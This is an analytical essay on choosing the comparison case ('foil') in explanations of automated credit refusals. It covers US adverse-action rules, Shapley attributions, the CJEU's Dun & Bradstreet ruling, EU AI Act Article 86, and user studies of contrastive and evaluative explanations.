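A lender that uses a neural network still has to give its actual reasons for a decision, despite changes to the law in 2025 and 2026. Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB had issued circulars, including one in 2022, stating that lenders owe accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew them in 2025 along with much of its other guidance, but they had only clarified a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation. A final rule of April 2026 then removed the "effects test",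 under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. The rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

### Compared with which applicants?

The regulation does not prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but the official interpretation describes two. Both compare the points the applicant received for each factor with an average, and select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

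These two reference cases can produce different notices. To illustrate, we can turn the loan model into a scorecard based on the margin between approval and decline. An applicant gets 3.5 points for not having high debt, 2.5 for not having missed payments and 4 for a long credit history. The declined applicant gets no points. The lowest total among approved applicants is 7.5, which goes to those whose only adverse feature is missed payments. The table shows how far the declined applicant falls below each average.

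| Feature | Applicants who just passed | All applicants, eight types equally common | All applicants, three quarters with a short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Short history | 4 | 2 | 1 |

When she is compared with applicants who just passed, the reasons are her short history and high debt. Comparing her with all applicants adds missed payments as a third reason. If the lender then advertises to students, and three quarters of its applicants then have a short history, high debt becomes the main reason and short history the last, even though neither her file nor the model has changed.

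The comparison with all applicants includes people the lender declined, so it doesn't directly explain why she was declined rather than approved. It shows where her record is worse than usual. This may be a reasonable substitute if most applicants are approved, but the interpretation doesn't require that.

The word "passing" also implies a scoring system with one pass mark. If passing meant reaching a reviewer, we would use the margin between referral and decline. Everyone who barely passed at that margin has a short history and no missed payments, so missed payments would be the only reason for declining the applicant. The definition of adverse action supports reading "passing" as getting credit, because the lender refused her credit rather than a review.

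### A procedure for selecting reasons

Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons for refusing credit when a machine-learning model predicts the probability of default. The lender declines anyone whose probability exceeds a threshold. To explain a refusal, it picks a reference profile that it would approve and divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and the profile's among the model's features. The calculation uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default, because lenders usually fit such models on that scale.

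The method for dividing the difference is *Baseline Shapley*, which computes Shapley values against a single reference case. With two features, the contribution of the first is

½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

Here f is the log-odds of default, D₁ and D₂ are the declined applicant's values, and A₁ and A₂ are the approved reference's values. The formula switches the first feature from one value to the other, once with the second feature at the applicant's value and once with it at the reference value, and averages the two effects. With K features it needs 2^K runs of the model, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 features. They switch strongly correlated features together as one group, partly because changing only one could create an unrealistic combination of values.

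The demonstration used simulated credit-card data for 50,000 customers, with ten features and a threshold of 0.25. The reference profile took the 75th percentile of each feature and had a default probability of 0.016. The table gives each group's share of the difference for two declined applicants.

| Group of features | Applicant with a default probability of 0.294 | Applicant with a default probability of 0.858 |
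|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Overdue accounts | 0% | 75.7% |

The first applicant's notice would list the length of her credit history and then her credit inquiries. The second applicant's notice would list overdue accounts and then credit history.

Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile only as an illustration, and their method works with any approved reference. They describe a common practice of setting the reference at or near the best possible values, and suggest that percentiles such as the median are arguably more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, which would show the applicant the smallest changes she needs to make. Another option is the nearest boundary point she could reach by changing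 only certain features.

### How close should the reference be?

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure as a case study in how to justify a faithfulness metric. Selecting the factors with the largest contributions is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest score on a certain version of faithfulness correlation. For a notice N that names k factors, the score is the correlation between

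s(x) − s(x without D) and |N ∩ D| / k

across groups of factors D. Here s is the log-odds of default, and "without D" means that the factors in D take the reference values. The second quantity is the fraction of the notice's reasons that belong to D. A notice does well if the predicted risk falls furthest when D includes many of its reasons. Written this way, the procedure contains two choices that need a defence: the reference profile, and the treatment of factors that work together.

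Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be a profile close to the approval boundary. A notice gives the reasons a lender declined someone rather than approving them, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval, as it does in the first of the two official benchmarks. The notice is also meant to show people where their applications fell short. Someone who narrowly missed approval learns little about that from a comparison with an applicant the lender would have approved easily.

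The numbers from the Wells Fargo illustration support them. The first applicant's log-odds were −0.88 and the threshold corresponds to −1.10, so she missed approval by about 0.22. The reference profile's log-odds were −4.12, so the attribution divides a difference of 3.24, of which 7% lies between her and approval and 93% between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Her three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and their effect in this model was roughly linear, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. A notice that lists the length of her credit history first makes approval look much further away than it was.

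The official interpretation also accepts the average of all applicants, so it supports this argument less than it might seem to. Nair and colleagues also give two practical reasons for caution. Lenders estimate the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain, and a reference that varies between applicants may be hard to explain to customers. In addition, more than one profile can be close to the boundary. The first applicant might have reached it through fewer inquiries or a longer credit history, but in the short term she can control only the number of inquiries.

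The boundary can also cause problems if the model's predictions jump there. Nair and colleagues describe a decision tree that gives everyone in a region the same default probability, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a dividing line get predictions that differ by the full size of the jump. Nair and colleagues argue that nobody could justify such a rule to applicants, and recommend continuous models. They also want predicted risk to move only in the expected direction, for example never falling as the number of overdue accounts rises. Otherwise a faithful notice might have to cite an apparent strength as the reason for a refusal.

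### When two factors work together

The other choice concerns interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, an applicant has a short credit history, high use of available credit, overdue accounts and credit inquiries. The first two add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Overdue accounts add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

The short history gets all 4 points in the half of the possible orders where it comes after high credit use, and none in the half where it comes first. The short history and high credit use therefore each contribute 2 points on average.

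| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if we correct only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list overdue accounts and inquiries. That pair has a correlation score of 0.69, the best of the six possible pairs, while the pair of interacting factors has the worst, 0.43. But correcting either interacting factor would reduce the applicant's predicted risk more than correcting either factor in the notice. If she were 3.5 points above the threshold, correcting only her credit use would lead to approval, but correcting only her overdue accounts would not. If the lender had a wrong figure for her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

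Dividing the 4 points avoids counting the same effect twice. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this supports the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. Regulation B doesn't define them that way. A notice doesn't include these shares, so an applicant could not tell that the lender had divided the points.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work either. Suppose a model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is adverse, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor. High debt and the short history have the same problem in the loan example. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of interactions open. Settling it would be hard without deciding whether the notice is mainly meant to record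 the decision or to show how to change it.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

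When CK asked for an explanation, the company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The case then reached a Viennese court, whose expert thought CK should receive, among other things, her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor.

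The Court of Justice held that the applicant has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A lender with a complex model therefore can't avoid choosing a foil by sending her all its formulas.

The judgment then comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. In a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes this only as something that could be appropriate. The Court therefore gave it as an example of an adequate explanation and did not make it compulsory.

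"A different result" does not specify which outcome is the foil, so a variation that leads only to a referral might count. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet produced a credit assessment and the phone operator refused the contract, so a different result could mean a better score or an actual contract. A better score might still have been too low for a contract.

According to the Court of Justice, the explanation should enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who contests a refusal normally wants an approval, which suggests that approval is the natural outcome foil. The GDPR also generally entitles people to human intervention when it permits a fully automated decision. A European applicant can therefore request a human reviewer without first finding out why the model did not refer her to one.

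The judgment doesn't specify a reference case either. It doesn't require the smallest variation, or one that the person could achieve, and it describes changes to the person's data rather than to her circumstances. As we saw with the applicant's debt, changing the debt field in a file can have a different effect from paying off the loan. An explanation that satisfies the judgment may help her challenge an error in the file but be poor financial advice.

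The Court drew a more definite contrast when it discussed CK's two credit assessments. It held that if the actual profiling produced a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet had reported to her, the meaningful information would include an explanation of the difference. This is one of Miller's bi-factual questions. Two procedures gave different results for the same person, so the answer has to lie in how they treated her data. Changing her data in only one of the procedures would not answer the question.

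Comparing CK with another customer would raise a separate problem, since that customer's data are protected too. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. A lender can usually avoid this by using an average or invented profile for the comparison instead of a real customer.

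These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in July 2026 that the European Commission's wider legislative package also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation.

### Article 86 and its date

The EU AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI systems, describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person requests the explanation from the *deployer*, which for a loan is the lender, not the company that built the system.

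Neither phrase names a foil. The "main elements" of a refusal could be the largest contributions to the decline score, which would put high debt first, or the features that separate decline from approval, which would put the short history first. Explaining the system's role seems to require another comparison, between the actual decision and the one the lender would have made without the system. That comparison might be simple to describe for an automatic refusal. But if a reviewer saw the model's recommendation before declining someone, the lender would have to know whether it changed the reviewer's decision, and altering the applicant's features can't show that.

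The date from which the right applies is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. As reproduced on the *Article 113* page, the amended Act applies from 2 August 2026, but one of its exceptions postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also identifies the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3.

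Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions listed in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Going by the wording, the Omnibus therefore postponed the high-risk duties but not the right to an explanation, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice the right may have little effect before December 2027. It covers high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. The delay also affects the instructions that a system's provider must give the deployer, so a lender that accepted the duty today might lack the information to meet it.

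### Are technical explanations enough?

Attribution methods can produce a list of reasons for any applicant, but several researchers doubt that the list necessarily satisfies these duties. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes Baseline Shapley values against a set of passing applicants and averages them, so the contributions add up exactly to the average difference between the applicant's score and theirs. The paper warns that this explains the chosen comparison but doesn't show that the references were appropriate.

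The paper also warns about grouping features. A large contribution from a group of features on revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem was high credit use, a high balance or a low limit, and a notice has to name something specific. A group's contribution also doesn't generally equal the sum of its members' separate contributions. For the second applicant in the Wells Fargo illustration, for example, the length of her credit history contributed 1.57 when Nair and colleagues calculated each feature separately. It contributed 1.79 when they grouped the other features, although neither her data nor the model had changed and the length of her credit history was still a separate feature.

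The objection by Afroogh and colleagues that an attribution is at best a hypothesis would be more serious, because a lender has to disclose its actual reasons. CK's case shows that even a simple explanation can fail to give those reasons, since equal weights apparently did not produce the assessment that lost her the contract. However, a lender can at least test the hypothesis on the model, which it could not do with a loan officer's account of his own reasons.

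A second reply is that the law requires less than the critics assume. Regulation B allows more than one method and does not require the lender to explain how a factor affected the result. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that a person can understand, but it need not include the full algorithm. A partial explanation can therefore be lawful if what it reports is accurate.

But a lawful explanation may still leave out what the applicant needs to know. By comparing her with applicants who just passed, the invented lender could send a notice with two reasons, "length of credit history" and "level of debt". Both correctly explain why she was declined rather than approved, but the notice would not show that she would still be declined if she corrected only one of them. A counterfactual of the kind described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could show this.

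## Do people understand or decide better when the foil is named?

A counterfactual can show the applicant something that a list of reasons leaves out, but she may still misread or ignore it. We need experiments with people to find out whether naming the foil helps. Much of the evidence concerns people who make decisions with AI advice, as a loan officer might, rather than people affected by those decisions.

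### A foil that predicts the reader's answer

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 628 American adults who read about fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One of them, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. A *unilateral* explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that people usually do it indoors and in groups, as Natalie prefers. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

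Buçinca and colleagues took the foil, resistance training, from a second model they had trained on choices people made without AI help. This model predicted the answer a person was most likely to give instead of the AI's.

Each participant answered 5 questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then another 5 alone to measure what they had learned. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time. The table shows the results, with the first column of figures adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

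| What participants saw | Correct answers afterwards | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted foil scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw unilateral explanations, a difference of less than half a question out of five. The effect size was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help (56% and 58%).

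The random foil helps separate the effect of the foil from that of the format. Explanations with random and predicted foils both compared two exercises and left out what the exercises had in common, but the random foil improved on the unilateral explanation by only 2 points. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from a foil that people would consider. The evidence is weak because the difference between the random and predicted foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice. The gap might be wider in medicine, where a random treatment could be obviously useless.

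Surprisingly, the participant's own answer didn't work better as a foil, even though it is the only one that can't be a wrong guess. This may be because participants whose first answer matched the AI's had nothing to contrast it with, so they got a unilateral explanation instead. The comparison with the group that had no AI may make the AI look more helpful than it was, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI. This shouldn't affect comparisons between the kinds of explanation.

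None of the foils protected people from the AI's mistakes. On questions the AI got wrong, participants with AI help answered 14% correctly, compared with 29% for those without it. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. A loan reviewer could be in the same position if the software wrongly recommended declining an applicant and the explanation compared declining only with asking for a second review, which would give the reviewer no reason to consider approval.

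### Shorter answers and more trust

A contrast can also make an explanation much shorter. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff describes a software agent that gets its own staff card to have coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has coffee is out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If somebody asks why the agent didn't use another person's card, the explanation has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans and found that once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same.

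He then asked people to judge a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing inattentive or inconsistent ones. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more, with median scores of 3.5 and 3.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 to 3.2 for full explanations. In two of the six scenarios they were also more confident that the system had done the right thing. They reported better understanding in only one scenario (p = 0.04), and with six comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

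Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident in the system's decision than people who read no explanation. Winikoff speculates that an overly long or complex explanation may reduce trust.

When participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. The choice of foil may explain one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation. The contrastive explanation in that scenario compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which would have explained why the robot didn't wait longer.

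More trust is useful only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes his systems as trustworthy, so his results don't show whether contrastive explanations would increase trust in a system that was wrong. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* also cites an experiment by Omeiza and others on self-driving vehicles. In that experiment, contrastive explanations didn't improve people's understanding significantly more than ordinary answers to why-questions, but they did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

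### Evidence for and against each option

Miller's survey helped popularise contrastive explanation in AI research, but he has since argued that it is the wrong tool for some decisions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes it as a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation, because it presents only the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. He imagines two friends with good judgement, one who always tells you what to do and why, and another who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose the first.

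His proposal, *evaluative AI*, works like the second friend. The software presents evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider. It may narrow down the list, but it doesn't recommend an option. Miller hopes this will stop people from fixating on one answer. He intends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a human is accountable and has time to think. It could therefore help someone reviewing referred loan applications, but it has no role in an automatic refusal, where there is no human decision to support.

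Evaluative AI still needs a foil, because evidence for one option is evidence against some alternative. The approach in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the *weight of evidence*, which in its usual form is

weight = log (P(evidence | option) / P(evidence | alternative))

If all eight kinds of applicant in the loan model are equally common, high debt separates decline from approval but not from referral. Its weight in favour of decline is therefore infinite when the alternative is approval and zero when it is referral. A screen that listed "high debt" as a reason to decline, without naming the alternative, would hide this difference.

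*From Evidence to Decision* reports two experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against each option than with a recommendation and an explanation. They also relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but used it slightly too little when it was right.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no such gain in accuracy. They asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as those who had no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

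Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias. That may be too harsh for this task, because people working without AI were strongly inclined to say the theme was absent, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. In lending, it would matter a great deal whether a similar shift made reviewers more willing to approve loans or more willing to refuse them.

### A test with legal decisions

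Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a larger benefit on a task closer to a real legal decision. European law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, used a simulated social network containing two illegal posts. They had to choose the legal provision each post violated and explain their choice. One group had no AI help, a second saw a single suggested provision with a short justification, and a third, the evaluative group, could read arguments for and against several provisions.

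Each participant with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and incorrect advice on the other. For the evaluative group, incorrect advice meant stronger arguments for the wrong provision. Even so, 74% of this group chose the correct provision when the AI was wrong, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion.

Accuracy fell most when the AI favoured a provision closely related to the correct one, such as the provision on incitement when the post was hate speech. Evaluative AI also helped most in these cases, where the evaluative group had about 11 times the odds of choosing correctly. When the AI favoured a provision unrelated to the post, the benefit estimated from the statistical model was almost zero, perhaps because people could already see that the advice was wrong.

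When the AI was right, 82% of the evaluative group and 87% of the other group chose correctly. This difference could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues couldn't rule out a real disadvantage. The evaluative group's median time was also about half a minute longer.

Evaluative AI did not improve the explanations that people wrote. Two raters found no reliable differences between the three groups in coverage of the legal requirements, reasoning or overall quality. Arguments for and against an option can evidently help someone make a better choice without helping them justify it. That would be a problem for a loan reviewer, whose reasons may have to go into the refusal notice. Better choices of provision also didn't lead to more measured action. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 92% of the evaluative group chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared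 with 81% of the other group, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The group with a single suggestion saw a one-sided justification, not a contrastive explanation, so the result doesn't show that evaluative AI is better than naming a foil. The evaluative group also saw more arguments and had no recommendation to follow, and either difference could have produced the benefit.

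### Why satisfaction is a weak measure

Researchers often ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation. For example, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports that people who supervised a collision-avoidance system for ships generally found contrastive explanations effective and satisfying. One said that seeing the alternatives made it easier to accept a proposed manoeuvre. This is useful to a designer, but seeing the alternatives can also make a bad manoeuvre easier to accept.

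*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people's satisfaction with an explanation can distinguish a useful one from an empty one. In the study, 189 Americans chose the ages at which fictional people should claim Social Security, the American public pension, to receive the most money. After each practice question, one group read an *actionable* explanation, such as that somebody with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read a *placebic* explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds no information. For the person with a long lifespan, this explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation.

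All three groups then took a test without explanations. Their answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 years after placebic ones and 2.87 years after none. The actionable group clearly did better than the placebic group. It also earned larger bonuses for accurate answers than the group without explanations, but its average error was not significantly lower. Yet the actionable and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction had almost no correlation with their errors (−0.07).

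People who made fewer errors on the test tended to be more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between errors and satisfaction). But they had seen their test results before they answered the survey, so they may have been rating their own success. In credit, the equivalent of a placebic explanation is telling an applicant that she failed to achieve a qualifying score. That explanation is not acceptable under American law, whether or not she is satisfied with it.

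Ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment had the same weakness, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which foil to use. Participants felt about equally competent and independent with a random foil and a predicted one, and their sense of competence did not correlate with how much they learned. They felt less competent when the explanation criticised their own first answer, although they learned about as much from it as from the predicted foil.

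### Asking people to predict the model

We can test understanding more directly by asking people to predict what a model will do. In *forward simulation*, they see an input and predict the output, which measures whether they have a good general idea of how the model behaves. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and its output, then predict how a particular change to the input would affect the output, or name a change that would lead to a particular output. This measures whether they know what made the difference in that case.

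When a test asks people to predict a model's decision, the explanation must not reveal it. Anyone who reads "We declined your application because" can predict that the model declined without understanding the model. Testers can avoid this by removing the explanations and using new cases, as Shymanski and colleagues did. Their test was close to forward simulation, because the correct answers came from the same pension calculator that the actionable explanations described. In the exercise experiment, however, the correct answers to the final questions came from a model of an expert's judgement, so a participant who had learned to predict the AI perfectly, including its mistakes, would have lost marks.

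For the declined applicant, counterfactual simulation could reveal a misunderstanding that a satisfaction survey would miss. Suppose her notice lists two reasons, her short credit history and her level of debt, and we ask her what the model would do if only the debt were gone. She might well predict approval, but the model would still decline her. If we asked about removing only her missed payments, which aren't listed in the notice, she might predict no change, but the model would refer her to a reviewer.

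These tests depend on a foil to different degrees:

| Test | What the tester must specify |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | No foil |
| Decision accuracy or skill | The correct decisions, but no foil |
| Forward simulation | The outcomes that people can choose from |
| Counterfactual simulation with a given change | A reference case, which is the changed input |
| Counterfactual simulation with a given target | An outcome foil |

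In forward simulation, the options participants choose from form a contrast class. If they only have to predict whether the model will decline, the foil is "anything but decline", and someone who can't tell a referral from an approval could still get full marks. In counterfactual simulation, the changed input determines which contrast participants have to understand. Removing the applicant's missed payments tests whether participants know what separates decline from referral, and removing the applicant's debt and short history tests whether they know what separates decline from approval.

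### From online experiments to loan refusals

The experiments on exercises, robots, word puzzles, illegal posts and pensions all recruited participants through Prolific, an online service, and gave them invented cases, so no participant had lost a loan or a job because of the decision they read about. The task on illegal posts was the closest to a real legal decision, but its participants were reporting someone else's conduct rather than contesting a decision about themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of how people use advice than of what a refused applicant would understand.

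Some signs suggest that the ideas would suit professionals. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Jacobs and others in which clinicians wanted a system to compare its suggestions with the existing standard of care, which would serve as the foil. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer. But neither shows whether doctors would make better diagnoses. Buçinca and colleagues expect that people might learn less in hiring than they did about exercise, because hiring offers fewer opportunities to learn.

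An average benefit can also hide differences between readers. After seeing explanations with the predicted foil, people who scored high on a scale of open-minded thinking answered 52% of the final questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who scored low. A lender can't select applicants for open-mindedness, so its explanations will reach both groups.

A foil may suit some readers better than others. If most refused applicants want to know why they weren't approved, a lender could reasonably use approval as the predicted foil for everyone, and a test might well find that applicants understood their refusals better on average. But the explanation still wouldn't answer the question of an applicant who wanted to know why no reviewer saw her file.

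## Who should choose the foil, and how should an evaluation report it?

No single foil suits every refused applicant, so someone has to choose one. That could be the applicant, the lender, a regulator, or an evaluator who follows a fixed rule.

### Four ways to choose

One argument for letting the applicant choose the foil is that she is the one asking the question. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that lenders set an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, and that a careful borrower may want a loan only at a low rate. Suppose the lender tells her that a higher income would get her a loan, but not that the loan would carry a high rate. She learns nothing about how to get the loan she wants, and may conclude that no better rate exists. However, applicants can choose only among outcomes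 they know about, and many may not know that the invented lender has a reviewer. An auditor also can't ask thousands of past applicants which foil they had in mind.

The lender knows all the outcomes and could easily name a foil for every refusal, but it has its own interests. According to Barocas and colleagues, the lender might let the applicant choose the target interest rate, or it might choose either the rate it thinks is right for her or the rate that earns it the most. The explanation could be accurate in all three cases, so a faithfulness test would not reveal the lender's motive.

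A regulator has no stake in a particular refusal, and if it prescribed the foil, different lenders' explanations would be comparable. American credit law comes close to prescribing approval as the foil. But a single rule can't cover every lender's outcomes or every applicant's question.

An evaluator could always use the runner-up, the outcome with the second-highest score, as the foil. Researchers who test explanations of image classifiers use versions of this rule, which is easy to reproduce and leaves the tester little room to favour a method. But in the loan model, the runner-up is referral for all three kinds of applicant the model declines. An auditor who followed the rule would never test whether the lender can explain why it declined someone instead of approving them.

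Letters to applicants should probably use the outcome they applied for as the default foil, list the other possible outcomes, and let them ask about any of these. An evaluation should cover the same foils, and someone other than the lender should select them.

### Finding an unspoken foil

The simplest way to find out which foil an applicant has in mind is to ask her. Lenders may worry about revealing too much, and Barocas and colleagues warn that people who can explore the effects of many changes may be able to reconstruct the model. Letting an applicant choose between two outcome foils reveals much less.

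Software can also infer the foil from context. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang do this for a smart office in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024). In their example, one rule turns a status light orange when people are using the meeting room, and another turns it green when the room is empty. When a user asks about the light, the software looks for the rule they probably expected to apply. It scores each candidate on four factors: how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that did apply, whether the user created it, how often it has run, and how often the software has already explained it. It then ranks the candidates by how close they come to the best score on every factor.

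In one test, Alice sees people leaving a meeting and wonders why the light is still orange. Her own rule, which turns the light green when the room is empty, scores 0.83 out of 1. A rule that turns the lights off in the evening scores 0.45, and one that turns them blue when rain is likely at lunchtime scores 0.36, so the software explains why the light is orange rather than green. The result depends on giving the four factors equal weight, since the evening rule had run more often than Alice's and the software had explained the rain rule more often. Herbold and colleagues made up these counts and tried only four situations, without a user study, so we can't tell how often the software would guess correctly. A lender would also have less information for guessing the foil, because applicants don't write its rules and many have never had an explanation from it.

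A third option is to derive the foil formally. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) does this for programs that represent a case as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. If nobody names a foil, the foil is every argument that directly attacks the fact. In an example adapted from a system at the Dutch police, the program judges a web shop to be fraudulent. Two arguments attack this conclusion. One is that the police had no reason to investigate, because the customer withdrew the complaint. The other is that the shop's suspicious web address doesn't count against it, because the address is on an official register. The explanation can then be that the police already know the owner, which defeats the first argument, and that the registration recently ended, which defeats the second.

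This method doesn't require a guess about the user, but it doesn't identify which attacking argument she has in mind. Borg and Bex accept that no single strategy suits every application. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether somebody qualifies for a loan, they suggest using the opposite answer as the foil. In the loan model, the opposite of "decline" is "anything but decline", which again doesn't distinguish approval from referral.

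### Why the lender should not choose alone

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations work differently when the two sides have opposing interests. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to contest its decision has no incentive to provide one.

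They argue that an explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it is correct, but that a complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation of a decision, because every method depends on assumptions about what to measure. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model itself, so it can pick whichever explanation is hardest to contest. It doesn't have to falsify anything, and an outsider will struggle to object, because each choice is defensible.

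Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction about one person's income. A version of SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals they generated for a typical person with one model also worked on another model that had made the same decision about that person.

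Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions, and naming the foil and the reference case would reduce it. Bordt and colleagues anticipate a similar reply and answer that the differences between methods are what give the bank its freedom. Naming the foil would not have been enough in their German credit result, because the dataset has only two outcomes and all of the 100 or more counterfactuals already had the same outcome foil. Somebody must also decide how to measure distance and which features may change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds a further choice by distinguishing counterfactuals that give necessary reasons from those that give sufficient ones, and reports that nearly all existing methods produce a single family of the sufficient kind.

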